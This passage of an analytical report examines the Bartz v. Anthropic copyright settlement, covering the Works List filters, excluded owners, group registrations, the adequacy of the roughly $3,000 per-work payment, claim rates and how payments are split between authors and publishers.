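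Class Counsel and their experts identified the books by extracting ISBNs from the text of the files and by using descriptions written by users of the pirate libraries. They then compared the results with Copyright Office records and commercial ISBN databases, mainly Bowker and ISBNdb, according to *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. They reviewed many entries by hand. Cader (2025) reported in *More Anthropic Settlement Documents and Answers Take Shape* that the corrected list filed that September had 482,460 works.

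Alsup had made a list of this kind a condition of certifying the class. His class certification order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California required a table with each book's title, author, publisher, registration number, registered author and claimant, and ISBN or ASIN. It limited the class to books with "complete information". A book with a gap in its record could therefore be excluded even if Anthropic had downloaded it and its owner had registered it on time.

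Some authors expected their books to be on the list because they had found them in *The Atlantic*'s database of LibGen files. That database shows LibGen as of March 2025, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*, but Anthropic downloaded nothing from LibGen after July 2021. Anthropic therefore did not get books that were added to LibGen later, unless they were in the 2022 PiLiMi download.

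### What the filters were for

Anthropic had opposed a class action by arguing that nobody could work out which books it had copied and who owned them. Alsup responded by limiting the class to books whose copying and ownership could be established from existing records. Each requirement removed something the authors would otherwise have had to prove book by book.

| Requirement | What it did for the case | Books it excluded |
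|---|---|---|
| ISBN or ASIN | Linked a downloaded file to a copyright registration | Books with neither number |
| Registration within five years of publication | Let a jury presume that the copyright was valid and the certificate accurate | Unregistered books and older books registered late |
| Registration before the download, or within three months of publication | Made statutory damages available to every owner | Books whose owners registered them only after the piracy |

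The case for the first filter comes from Books3, the first pirate collection that Anthropic downloaded. Its files came without a catalogue, and some had names as vague as "math". Even a full title and author could match several editions, each with its own copyright. Alsup refused to certify a Books3 class for this reason, which hurt one of the named plaintiffs. Kirk Wallace Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* appears only under Books3 in the class certification order's list of downloads, so the settlement pays Johnson's company for *The Feather Thief* but not for that book.

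Alsup wrote that the third filter, which limited the class to timely registrations, avoided a conflict between members' interests. An owner who qualifies for statutory damages can ask for at least $750 for ordinary infringement, while one who does not has to prove what the infringement cost her. If the class had included both, the lawyers would have been bargaining for two groups with claims of very different value.

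He thought actual losses might be provable for a whole class. AI companies had bought books at blanket, tiered or mass-market prices, he noted, so the same evidence could show what Anthropic would have paid for any of them. A class action over unregistered books may therefore have been possible, but damages would have been based on the price of each book, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

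Dropping the filters and adding all four million different works would have raised Anthropic's bill by about $10.5 billion, at $3,000 for each work beyond 500,000. If the total had stayed fixed instead, each work would have brought in $375 before deductions, and owners with timely registrations would have given up claims worth at least $750 each in an ordinary infringement case. Martínez-Olguín could not have imposed either result, since she could only accept or reject the proposed deal.

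### Who was left out

Unregistered books were the largest category left off the list. Stacy Werner, a lawyer who has written seven books, complained at the May hearing about publishers that had failed to register their authors' copyrights. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) had warned in September that many authors were discovering their books were unregistered, including some whose contracts required the publisher to register them. Authors could still register their books themselves, but doing so in 2025 was too late for a download that ended in August 2022. George Tombs said more broadly that Anthropic had probably used many unregistered works in training.

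The registration requirement is harsh on authors in Werner's position, who lost about $3,000 because someone else failed to register their books. But that failure had also weakened their legal claim against Anthropic before the settlement existed. If an author's contract promised registration, the author may have a better claim against the publisher for breach of contract, and the settlement with Anthropic does not remove that claim.

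Eight Italian publishers also objected, among them Garzanti, Longanesi and Newton Compton. Lea Victoria Bishop, the law professor, pointed out that foreign copyright owners do not have to register in the United States before suing there, and she estimated that the settlement left out more than two million of their works, according to Authors Alliance. That estimate is plausible given the 2.5 million works in languages other than English, although some of those have American owners and many foreign books are in English.

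Class Counsel answered in their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* that any author or publisher can register a work, so the class definition does not exclude foreign publishers or authors who write in other languages. The rule is formally the same for everyone, but a Milan publisher with no American edition had little reason before 2022 to register an Italian novel in the United States. Bishop's argument is also incomplete, because foreign owners can sue without registering but, like American owners, need a timely registration to get statutory damages.

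Matthew Chase objected on behalf of authors who use pen names. He argued that they could follow the Copyright Office's own practice on pseudonyms and still be missed, and that self-published authors suffered most because their names did not cleanly match the list. The list takes names from both copyright registrations and ISBN databases, and these may differ for an author who uses a pen name. The difference should be harmless when the same ISBN appears in the file and on the registration. When no number connects them, someone has to match by name, which Class Counsel called "difficult, costly, and prone to error". Self-published ebooks that carry only an Amazon number are probably the most exposed to this problem. The objection is credible, but Chase would have needed examples of qualifying books that the matching had missed to show how often it failed.

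Authors with pen names whose books are on the list also risk being identified. In his order of 18 November 2025, Alsup ruled that the public would be able to see who received how much, and gave the example of a table of payments by legal name and registration number. With such a table, anyone could look up the registration number and connect a pen name to a legal name.

Other objectors believed that their books met every requirement but had been left off the list. Watkins Media and Collective Ink were among the publishers that asked for additions. At the hearing, Natasha Grace asked the judge for a procedure through which authors could submit titles that Class Counsel had wrongly omitted. The list was 17,540 works short of the 500,000 at which Anthropic would have owed more, so works could be added at no cost to the company. Other class members would have received less, but even 17,540 additions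 would have lowered the average gross payment only from $3,109 to $3,000, or by about 3.5 per cent.

### What the excluded owners kept

Martínez-Olguín overruled all the requests to add books. She found that the objectors lacked standing, adopted Alsup's explanation of the filters, and held that owners of unlisted books lose nothing because their claims are "preserved and unaffected by the Settlement". She acknowledged that some missing works might satisfy the other criteria and applied the same reasoning to them. She wrote that a fixed list leaves no doubt about which claims the settlement releases.

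The owner of a qualifying book that Class Counsel missed can still sue Anthropic. Because she registered her copyright in time, she can ask for between $750 and $150,000, depending on whether she proves ordinary or wilful infringement, though the court could award as little as $200 if Anthropic shows that it reasonably believed its copying was fair. She can also ask the court to make Anthropic pay her lawyers. Her position is similar to that of someone who opted out, except that she never had the choice of taking the settlement money. She has three years to sue, which courts in the Ninth Circuit generally count from when the owner knew or should have known of the infringement.

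The answer is much weaker for an owner who registered late or never. Without a timely registration, she can recover only her actual losses and any of Anthropic's profits that she can trace to the infringement. Alsup suggested that one measure of the loss was the price Anthropic later paid for a copy of the same book, which could be about $20. Profits would be hard to trace because he had ruled that training was fair use, so only what the company earned by keeping a pirated copy in its library would count. She also cannot recover her lawyers' fees, and if her work is American, she must register it before she can sue. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* described a lawsuit over one pirated book as a gamble in which legal fees would probably far exceed the recovery, and for this owner they almost certainly would.

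A new class action could spread the cost of suing. At $20 a book, two million unregistered works would come to $40 million, enough to interest a law firm. But the lawyers would have to identify the books and their owners without the registrations that made the first class manageable, and they would still have to defeat Anthropic's fair use defence.

The judge was right that the settlement took nothing from these owners, but the right they kept has little practical value and had little before the settlement. Their main grievance is with the registration rules in the Copyright Act, which Martínez-Olguín had no power to change. Rejecting the settlement would have sent the class back towards trial without bringing unregistered authors any closer to payment.

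### Victoria Pinder's novels

Pinder was a class member and had registered her books, but she objected that one registration covered several of them and that the settlement counts books sharing a registration number as one work. According to Authors Alliance, she said at the hearing that four of her works were on the list under a single number, TX0008716839. She therefore gets one share, estimated at about $3,127. If the four novels had been registered separately, she would have received about $12,509.

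The number of books in dispute may be much larger. Pinder referred to "40+" books under a single group registration number in her written objection, as quoted by Authors Alliance, and again described more than 40 independently published novels in a later reply. Separate shares for 40 books would come to about $125,000. Both figures could be correct if the registration covers more than 40 novels and only four are on the Works List, but the accounts of her filings and of the hearing do not explain the difference.

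Pinder reported that Class Counsel told her separate payments could be a "windfall". That is hard to reconcile with how they had presented the deal. Under the October version of the notice, "each unique work (or title)" with a valid claim was to receive the same amount. In his preliminary approval opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup had justified equal awards because Anthropic had pirated the works alike. If it downloaded four of Pinder's novels, that reasoning supports four awards. An author who had registered four such novels separately would have received four shares.

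There was a good practical reason to count registration numbers rather than ISBNs. An ISBN identifies one edition in one format, so a novel sold as a hardback, a paperback and an ebook can have three. Counting ISBNs would have paid some owners several times for one book. But counting registration numbers treats several books as one when they share a registration. Class Counsel could have avoided this by counting the different titles under each number. The list already has a column for titles drawn from ISBN databases, and Class Counsel had checked entries by hand for other purposes.

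The Copyright Act allows one award of statutory damages per work, not per registration, and it treats all the parts of a compilation (a collection assembled from separate pieces) as one work. Anthropic could have argued at trial that Pinder's novels were a compilation because she had registered them together, but Ninth Circuit decisions make that argument doubtful. In Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton Broadcasting (1997), the court counted each episode of a television series as a separate work. In VHT v. Zillow (2023), it upheld separate awards for property photographs that their owner had registered together. An important consideration is whether each item has economic value of its own, and a novel that readers buy separately plainly does.

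A settlement does not have to give each class member what they would win at trial, and some rough counting is unavoidable with nearly half a million works. But Alsup adopted his rule of one recovery per work so that Anthropic would not pay twice when it had downloaded two copies of a book, or when an author and a publisher both claimed for it. He did not discuss different books under one registration.

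Class Counsel also answered that any author can register works individually. This did not help Pinder, because a new registration in 2026 would fail the timing test and could not earn her another share. Individual registration would have helped only an author who knew, before Anthropic's downloads, that a later settlement would count registration certificates.

Martínez-Olguín dropped that answer and did not give another about how to count. She considered challenges to group registration together with requests to add works, including requests from federal employees, whom the class definition excludes. She overruled them all because only works on the list are in the class. Her July order explains the counting unit only in a footnote about another author, Houghton, who was confused by the claim numbers JND had assigned. There she accepted Class Counsel's explanation that the registration number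 is a unique identifier and produces a definite count of 482,460. This explains how the list avoids counting a registration twice, but not why an owner of four listed novels should receive one payment.

The judge's main reason for overruling the exclusion objections was that an owner of an unlisted book gets no money but keeps her claim. That reason does not apply to Pinder's four novels, which are on the list, so she gives up her claims over all four and is paid for one. If the same registration also covers 36 or more novels that are not listed by title, it is unclear whether she has released those claims too. The listed registration number suggests that she has, but the list also identifies works by title. The judge had defended the list as a way to avoid this kind of doubt.

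Correcting Pinder's count would have cost other owners little, about two cents per claimed book for three extra shares or about 27 cents for 39. But a correction would have had to cover everyone with a group registration, and Martínez-Olguín did not say how many there were. That was a reason to ask Class Counsel for a count before ruling, particularly since Rule 23(e) requires a settlement to treat class members equitably relative to each other.

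Pinder could have kept her separate claims only by opting out before 9 February 2026, two months before she objected. She would then have had to sue Anthropic herself. Four awards at the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement would have totalled $3,000, slightly less than her single share. At the maximum for wilful infringement, they would have totalled $600,000.

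## Whether about $3,000 a book was enough

Each listed work with a valid claim gets the same share of the fund, about $3,109 before deductions. Twenty of the 54 people and companies who wrote to the court called the sum too small, the most common complaint after omissions from the list. To overrule these objections, Martínez-Olguín had to find the relief adequate, which depended on what the class could realistically have won at trial.

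### The objectors' case

According to Authors Alliance, Robert Jacobson argued at the May hearing that $3,000 was a small fraction of $150,000, the most that the Copyright Act allows for one work. He added that authors could not calculate a proportionate payment without knowing how Anthropic had used each book in training. Ramsey Hootman asked why one payment was enough if the company continued to profit from the books. Robert Sappington calculated that the payment was 98.8 per cent below the maximum, but he thought the maximum was $250,000. The payment is about 98 per cent below the actual maximum of $150,000.

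Other objectors argued that the total was too small. Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* summarises their argument that Anthropic had gained more from the piracy than it was paying, and that $1.5 billion would not deter companies with such high valuations. Anthropic's fundraising gives this some support, since by March 2026 it had closed at least one financing of $5 billion or more, over three times the settlement. Authors Alliance quotes an objector named Johnson, who wrote that the deal made it "cheaper to steal human IP and settle later than to license it fairly".

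Whether piracy was cheaper depends on the alternative. Under Alsup's fair use ruling, Anthropic did not need a licence to train on a book it had bought and scanned, and a copy might have cost $20. The $1.5 billion settlement comes to $375 for each of the roughly four million different works that Anthropic pirated, including those it paid nothing for. Piracy therefore cost more than buying the books would have, although this ignores the cost of scanning them and whatever Anthropic gained by having them sooner. Johnson, however, was comparing the settlement with a licence. If a higher court decides that training requires one, $375 may be less than Anthropic would have had to pay for it.

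Dale Carson objected to equal payments because he thought books with a more important function than "fiction and humor", and books that Anthropic's models referred to often, should earn more. Class Counsel answered that Anthropic had downloaded millions of files without regard to the value of any one of them. This also answers part of Jacobson's complaint, because the surviving claims were about downloading and keeping pirated copies, so a book's usefulness in training had little bearing on what its owner could win.

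### What a verdict could have been worth

Statutory damages cover an enormous range, and multiplying by 482,460 works makes it wider.

| Award per work | Where it comes from | Total for the class |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was fair | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement, before deductions | $1.5 billion |
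| $30,000 | Maximum without proof of wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The payment of about $3,000 a book is about four times the ordinary $750 minimum for statutory damages and 2 per cent of the $150,000 maximum. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the final list of works is too short for damages that high. Even $200 billion would require 1.3 million works at the maximum.

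Class Counsel and both judges preferred to compare the payment with the $750 minimum. Martínez-Olguín described that minimum inconsistently. In her July order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she called $3,000 four times the minimum for "willful" infringement, then quoted Alsup, who had called it four times the minimum for ordinary infringement. She used Alsup's version again when discussing fees. The "willful" wording had appeared in April in Class Counsel's *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*.

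Alsup's description is clearer. Proof of wilfulness raises the top of the range from $30,000 to $150,000 but leaves the bottom at $750. The slip does not affect the arithmetic, but it could suggest that authors who proved wilful piracy should have expected about $750, when they could have asked for up to 48 times the settlement payment.

Alsup also noted in his October opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. Class Counsel's source was *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act*, a 2023 study by Benjamin Brady, Roy Germano and Christopher Sprigman. The figure is a useful check on hopes of $150,000, but it is a weak guide to what a jury would award against a company that had downloaded seven million pirated books.

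At the September 2025 hearing, Alsup said damages might have been even lower, "$1 or $5 or $10", because Anthropic could lawfully have bought used books for a dollar each. Those figures reflect a copyright owner's actual loss, but class members had registered in time to choose statutory damages instead, which would have been at least $200 a book if they won. The low price of used books could still have persuaded a jury to award close to that minimum.

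### How the risks reduce that value

A court judges a settlement by how likely the class was to win, how much a jury would probably have awarded, and how long payment would have taken, not by the best possible verdict. Settlements for a small fraction of the maximum are common. Class Counsel cited *Cottle v. Plaid* (2021), in which a judge in the same district approved payments of $10 to $39, less than 1 per cent of the $5,000 per violation that the law allowed.

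The authors' first risk was losing class certification before trial. On 31 July 2025 Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission under Rule 23(f) to appeal the certification immediately. The court had not ruled on that request when the parties settled on 25 August. A reversal would have left each copyright owner to sue alone, and few would have found that worthwhile. Anthropic had also asked Alsup to reconsider his fair use ruling or let the company appeal it immediately, and he was due to hear that motion three days after the settlement.

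Alsup saw "almost no risk" that the main issues in the case would undo the class. He was more concerned that disputes over who owned the books might. His view deserves some weight because he knew the record, but the Ninth Circuit would have decided the petition.

At trial, Anthropic could have tried again to show that keeping a pirated library was fair use. When Alsup refused to pause the case in August 2025, he wrote that the company might yet "persuade the jury to find facts vindicating it completely". Even if the authors had won, they would have had to prove wilfulness to get more than $30,000 a work. Anthropic could have argued for the $200 minimum, citing the ruling that training was fair use.

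The trial judge could have cut a very large verdict if it went far beyond the evidence, and an appeals court would have considered fair use afresh. The constitutional guarantee of due process also limits awards that are grossly out of proportion to the wrong, which matters when a court multiplies a statutory sum by hundreds of thousands. Martínez-Olguín quoted a 2021 ruling in a privacy case against Facebook, in which the judge warned that a multi-billion-dollar verdict could itself put the class's recovery at risk.

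This is a good reason not to use $72 billion as a benchmark. It is a much weaker response to the objection that the class should have held out for $3 billion, because that would be about $6,200 a work, well within the range for ordinary infringement.

Anthropic's ability to pay mattered too. Wolters Kluwer called the case "bet-the-company" litigation, and Martínez-Olguín counted a change in Anthropic's finances among the risks of continuing. A class member named Bond, who supported the settlement, also worried about whether Anthropic could pay. But the threat of ruin also gave the authors leverage, because it gave Anthropic a reason to pay more to settle.

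### An illustrative calculation

Martínez-Olguín did not estimate the odds of any of these outcomes, so the percentages below are invented only to show which assumptions matter. In both examples, the class has a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing because it loses its certification, the trial or an appeal. The examples differ only in how likely a jury is to award $30,000 a work.

| Final result per work | Large award unlikely | Large award more likely |
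|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 40% |
| $750 | 42% | 33% |
| $5,000 | 15% | 15% |
| $30,000 | 3% | 12% |
| **Average per work** | **$1,965** | **$4,598** |
| **Average for the class** | **$948 million** | **$2.22 billion** |

On the first set of assumptions, $1.5 billion is a very good deal for the authors, and on the second it is a poor one. The settlement equals the expected result of a trial when the chance of a $30,000 award is about 7 per cent. The chance of winning matters less than one might expect. If the authors in the first example were certain to win, with the same mix of awards, the average would rise only to $1.58 billion. Delay matters even less. A three-year wait would reduce the $2.22 billion to $1.92 billion, using a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and ignoring any interest on the judgment.

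An average also doesn't show the risk each author bears. In the second example, where a trial is worth more on average than the settlement, an owner still has a 73 per cent chance of getting $750 or nothing. A law firm with many cases can accept that gamble more easily than a novelist with one book. A judge protecting absent class members can therefore reasonably approve a settlement worth somewhat less than the average trial result.

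The value of the case thus depended largely on whether a jury would have punished Anthropic with a large award, so the evidence of wilfulness was especially important. Martínez-Olguín did not assess that evidence when she ruled on the amount. She found that the objections lacked "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial", and relied on Alsup's opinion that the case was strong but uncertain. Alsup had supervised the case through most of the evidence-gathering and called $3,000 "a very good settlement for what was done here". His view deserves weight, but he did not publish odds for a trial either.

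She had good reason to find that the objectors had not shown that the amount was inadequate. Most compared $3,000 with the maximum award and, as she noted, did not explain why the settlement was insufficient given the risk of losing. The settlement looks defensible under a wide range of assumptions, but someone who thought a five-figure award had even a one-in-ten chance could reasonably have considered it too low.

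### Demands that money could not meet

Several objectors wanted to change what Anthropic does with books:

- Hale asked for the deletion of what she or he called "fraudulently-gained 'AI'", and James Sills for the destruction of every book that Anthropic's models use.
- Burke-Garcia, Pierce Story and Jacobson wanted a licensing system. Jacobson also wanted Anthropic to disclose how it had used each book in training.
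- Stewart wanted Claude to credit authors' works in its answers.
- DesJardins wanted Anthropic to stop training on scanned books.
- Ruden asked the judge to make the parties go to trial.

Martínez-Olguín ruled that the business changes went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. She could not have added them herself, and the authors probably would not have won most of them at trial either. Alsup had already ruled that training and scanning purchased books were fair use, and the lawsuit did not concern Claude's output. The authors would have had to overturn his ruling on appeal before they could stop the training or scanning or have the models deleted.

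A licence would also have had a drawback for authors, because they would have had to give Anthropic permission for future use. In 2011 a judge rejected the Google Books settlement, over Google's scanning of library books, because it would have released authors' future claims. Anthropic's settlement covers only past conduct and gives the company no permission for future use. Story complained that this made the release "overly narrow", and Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release benefits the class.

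She pointed to the destruction of the pirated files and to the claims authors keep over AI output and later conduct. Class Counsel cited those claims in response to Sappington, who feared losing future claims over models already trained on his work. They also partly address Hootman's question about continuing profits. But as long as Alsup's view of training stands, a claim over future training on a purchased book has little value.

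She also quoted Anthropic's representation that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any of its "commercially released large language models". Class Counsel's March motion described this more broadly, as a certification that Anthropic had not used the pirated books "in any released model". The differences matter:

- The statement covers only models that Anthropic released commercially.
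- It does not mention Books3.
- It does not rule out training on the same titles from another source, such as scans of purchased copies.
- It is a representation in a contract. The written certification that Anthropic owes concerns the destruction of the files.

Liz Hyder disputed the statement, writing that one of Anthropic's models "outputs entire books". Class Counsel replied that she had not identified a pirated book that a model had reproduced, and that Anthropic could lawfully train on its scans. Even if Hyder was right about the output, the statement could still be true, because the text could have come from a scan. Martínez-Olguín relied on the statement without finding that it was true.

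Martínez-Olguín rejected Ruden's request for a trial for a different reason, quoting an earlier ruling that a settlement can go ahead even if some class members judge the risks differently and would rather have a trial. Owners who wanted a trial could have opted out and sued for themselves. The trial Ruden requested would have put everyone else's payment at risk too.

### What the claims rate shows

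Participation was high, despite Story's warning early in the year that the number of claims did "not bode well for full participation". Class members had claimed 54 per cent of the listed works by 19 March, 91.3 per cent by 16 April and 92.77 per cent by the May hearing. Writer Beware noted that participation in class actions is below 10 per cent by some estimates, and Class Counsel cited a case in which a judge had called 9.26 per cent higher than average. Martínez-Olguín used the 91.3 per cent figure to reject Story's objection and to show that the class's response was "overwhelmingly favorable".

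Claims covered more than 91 per cent of the works, which is strong evidence that the money will reach the owners of nearly all the books. It is much weaker evidence of how many owners took part. Authors Alliance pointed out that some large publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of books, so the percentage of authors and publishers who claimed is probably lower. Reuters reported that after the ruling Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told the press that more than 91 per cent of "authors and publishers" had claimed, but the court record supports that figure only for works.

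The timing of the claims also suggests that many came from publishers. Class members claimed another 175,681 works between 19 March and 16 April, more than a third of the list. Class Counsel had said in March that they still expected claims from "some of the largest class members". Lea Victoria Bishop, the law professor, had warned, using hypothetical numbers, that if 60 per cent of works had been claimed, publishers might account for 55 percentage points and authors for only five. She asked the judge to look at how many authors had filed claims, but the July order does not include that number.

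The number of claims does not measure how many class members were satisfied with about $3,000 a book. Once the opt-out deadline had passed in February, they had nothing to gain by not claiming, so even an author who thought the amount was an insult had every reason to claim it. The 175,681 works claimed after 19 March therefore show only that their owners preferred some money to none. The figure also counts works rather than people. One owner's claim is enough to mark a book as claimed, and the settlement administrator sends any identified co-owner a cheque even without a separate claim.

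High participation also reduced the payment for each book, since claimants share the whole fund. Publishers Weekly, quoted in Currier (2026), reported in April that the payment would be close to $3,000 a work, down from the $4,876 implied by the claims in March.

The declarations that Class Counsel filed from writers' and publishers' organisations are better evidence of support. Leaders of five American authors' groups, including the Authors Guild and the Romance Writers of America, called the settlement "a genuine success". These groups had followed the case closely and could compare the deal with the alternatives, although they could not speak for every author. Charles Graeber, one of the three named plaintiffs, was proud that the authors had won "a meaningful number" from Anthropic but hesitated to call the result an all-out win, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the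 $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

Some discontent came from people who wanted the money but disagreed over their share. Albanese (2026), in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*, reported that the number of disputes between claimants was growing by the end of October 2026. Kim Pawlak, executive director of the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, had asked the court to recognise the burden the claims process placed on authors facing better-resourced publishers.

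## How each payment is divided between author and publisher

Each claimed book earns one payment, and many books have at least two owners in the class. The *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025), which Class Counsel filed on 22 September 2025, sets the rules for sharing that payment. Lea Victoria Bishop and an objector named Ruden challenged the plan, and James Sills reported how much of one payment a publisher wanted. Martínez-Olguín approved the plan in July 2026. Six weeks later, authors began to see what their publishers had claimed.

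### From the fund to each owner

The settlement administrator, JND, subtracts fees, expenses, awards and a reserve from the fund, then divides the rest equally among the books with at least one valid claim. How each book's share is split depends on the type of book and who owns the rights.

| Type of book | How the owners share the payment |
|---|---|
| Trade or university-press book | Half to the authors and half to the publisher, unless a claimant asks for another split |
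| Education work | According to the contract, with no default |
| Book with a single owner, such as a self-published title or a work made for hire | All to that owner |

Co-authors divide the authors' half equally. If a university press and three co-authors all accept the default on a $3,000 payment, the press gets $1,500 and each author $500.

The even split is optional because nobody could review every contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). Writer Beware traces the even split to a common contract clause that divides any money recovered from an infringer equally between author and publisher. This clause is a good basis for the default because the settlement is that kind of recovery.

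Class Counsel found no split common enough to serve as a default for education works, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025). These are works from publishers that specialise in books for teaching students and professionals. Each claimant enters a percentage in good faith, based on the contract, but does not have to supply the contract at that stage.

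If the percentages conflict, JND shows each claimant what the others entered and helps them negotiate. If the claimants cannot agree, the dispute can go to the special master, Theodore K. Cheng, and nobody can appeal his decision. The disputed money stays in an interest-bearing account in the meantime.

### When only one owner files a claim

Bishop, the law professor, objected that publishers could collect money that authors failed to claim. She thought the unclaimed money should go to the state or to charity, according to Authors Alliance.

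If a publisher claims a book and its author does not, JND, the settlement administrator, must notify the author, who can then file her own claim within 70 days or by the general deadline, whichever is later. If she doesn't, JND still sends her a cheque for the share that the publisher's form gave her. JND must follow up if she does not cash it within 60 days, and must send at least one more cheque about 120 days after final approval. If she has not taken the money within 18 months of final approval (by 20 January 2028), JND pays it to the publisher.

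The rule also works in reverse, so an author who claims alone can eventually collect her publisher's share. That will probably happen less often, because publishers have more at stake and have staff to file claims. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and Writer Beware calculated that half of $3,000 for each comes to $21.1 million. An author with one Bloomsbury book would get $1,500. In the plan's own example of an unclaimed share, the author's half goes to the publisher.

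Still, an author can be paid without filing anything, which is more generous than a process that pays only claimants. Two other features of the plan could cost her more:

- A class member who files no claim on time cannot challenge the split. If an education publisher claims 90 per cent and the author does not respond, her cheque is for 10 per cent.
- The 18 months run from final approval, but Anthropic's last instalment may not arrive until 25 September 2027. An author would then have less than four months to cash the cheque for that part of her share.

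### What a textbook author might get

According to Authors Alliance, Sills wrote that Elsevier had proposed to keep 88 per cent of the payment for one of his books. Sage, another academic publisher, emailed its authors in December 2025. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA, 2026) reported that Sage had told one author to claim 10 per cent, the royalty she earned on sales, and had warned that conflicting percentages could delay payment. In October 2026 TAA told the court that publishers were in many cases claiming 85 to 95 per cent, and some textbook authors reported claims as high as 100 per cent.

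The table applies some of these percentages to the first instalment of $2,203.56 a book, the figure in Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), and to a round total of $3,000.

| Publisher's share | First instalment: publisher | First instalment: author | Of $3,000: publisher | Of $3,000: author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default for other books) | $1,101.78 | $1,101.78 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 88% (Elsevier, according to Sills) | $1,939.13 | $264.43 | $2,640 | $360 |
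| 90% (Sage) | $1,983.20 | $220.36 | $2,700 | $300 |
| 95% (top of the range TAA gave the court) | $2,093.38 | $110.18 | $2,850 | $150 |

TAA asked the court on 22 December to order Sage to send a correction. TAA's executive director, Kim Pawlak, argued that a sales royalty is low because the publisher pays to produce, market and distribute the book, and that piracy involves none of those costs. She thought the settlement was closer to licensing income, which authors and publishers often share equally. She also warned that authors who expected only 10 per cent might not bother to claim, and that Sage could then receive the whole payment.

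Pawlak's point about costs is a good answer to Sage, but the comparison with licensing is imperfect because Anthropic gets no licence from the settlement. A clause about money recovered from infringers would fit better, if the contract has one. Pawlak's warning about unclaimed shares follows from the plan. Sage agreed in January to send a corrective email, and TAA withdrew its motion. JND was to tell any Sage authors who had already filed that they could revise their claims before 30 March.

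Bishop accepted the total as fair but argued that most of the money would go to publishers, according to Jane Friedman's *Copyright law professor files blistering objection in Anthropic case*. That could happen. Publishers would receive 59.5 per cent of the money if a quarter of the claimed books were education works with 88 per cent going to the publisher, and author and publisher split the payment equally for all the others. The publishers' share would be lower if authors owned some of the books outright and higher if publishers did.

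### The special master and the July ruling

Bishop also objected to Cheng, who she said had built a career representing publishers. Finally, she complained that Class Counsel did not help authors in disputes with publishers, although each dispute is "zero-sum".

Class Counsel had first planned to use Naomi Jane Gray, who apparently had a conflict of interest, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup denies and criticizes Bartz book authors' Counsel* (2025). They proposed Cheng at the end of October 2025, with Anthropic's agreement, and Alsup turned him down a week later. Alsup considered Cheng's rate of $1,000 an hour too high and his one-page declaration too thin to show whether he was qualified or had conflicts. Cheng had cited more than 800 arbitrations and mediations, some about intellectual property, but had listed no individual cases. Alsup allowed Class Counsel to submit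 a fuller declaration or choose someone else. He later appointed Cheng, before leaving the case, as the legal blog Scrivener's Error (2026) noted.

Class Counsel had proposed striking Bishop's objection because she was outside the class, but Martínez-Olguín answered the complaint about Cheng. She wrote in the July order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the court had "carefully reviewed" Cheng's credentials and his certification that he had no conflicts before appointing him.

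Alsup did that review, and his earlier refusal makes it more credible. A conflicts certification can show that Cheng has no disqualifying tie to the people in a dispute, but it doesn't fully answer Bishop's worry that years of working for publishers would influence how he read contracts. Martínez-Olguín could reasonably have replied that someone who understands publishing contracts has probably worked for one side or the other, but she did not discuss Cheng's past clients.

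She also did not discuss Bishop's points about unclaimed shares and help for authors. She found in general terms that the plan and the dispute process were fair. She did not mention Sills's figure of 88 per cent when discussing the plan, and she listed his objection only among requests for something other than money.

Before Class Counsel proposed Cheng, Ruden complained that the dispute process left out authors' agents. The judge mentioned this complaint but did not answer it. A formal role for agents could have helped, because an agent who negotiated a contract may understand its clauses better than the author does. But the plan does not stop authors from asking their agents for advice.

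Bishop's complaint about the lack of help was the most serious one left unanswered. Class Counsel represent both publishers and authors, so they cannot take an author's side against another class member. JND does not represent her either. Many large educational publishers had hired their own lawyers months before the disputes began, according to TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Case*. An author offered 12 per cent of $3,000 would gain another $1,140 by winning an even split, and a lawyer's fees could easily use that up. Authors could have shared that cost if the plan had provided separate lawyers for them as a group.

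The special master's procedure also favours parties that use it often. Claimants' submissions to him are confidential, so an author cannot read the arguments others have made about the same standard contract, while a publisher with hundreds of disputes can learn from each of its own. However, in November 2025, Alsup (2025) insisted that the special master be able to order limited disclosure of documents where there was a "clear-cut need", which could help an author who has lost her contract.

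### Wrong claims and a faulty portal

JND began sending claimants their combined claims in early September 2026. It gave them 30 days to contest the percentages, later extended to 60, as the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) confirmed.

Many authors found that publishers had claimed too much. Authors commonly told Writer Beware that some publishers had claimed half or all of the payment for books whose rights had gone back to the author, and that others had claimed all of it for books still in print. Many of these claims were mistakes. Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk-claim form, and HarperCollins corrected claims on books it no longer controlled. JND told authors on 10 September that certain publishers had meant to choose the default split and that it was changing their claims.

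Some of the apparent errors may have been valid claims. The Authors Guild says an author whose rights returned before 10 August 2022, the settlement's download date, should generally receive the full payment. If the rights returned later, the publisher may still be entitled to half, because it owned them when Anthropic copied the book.

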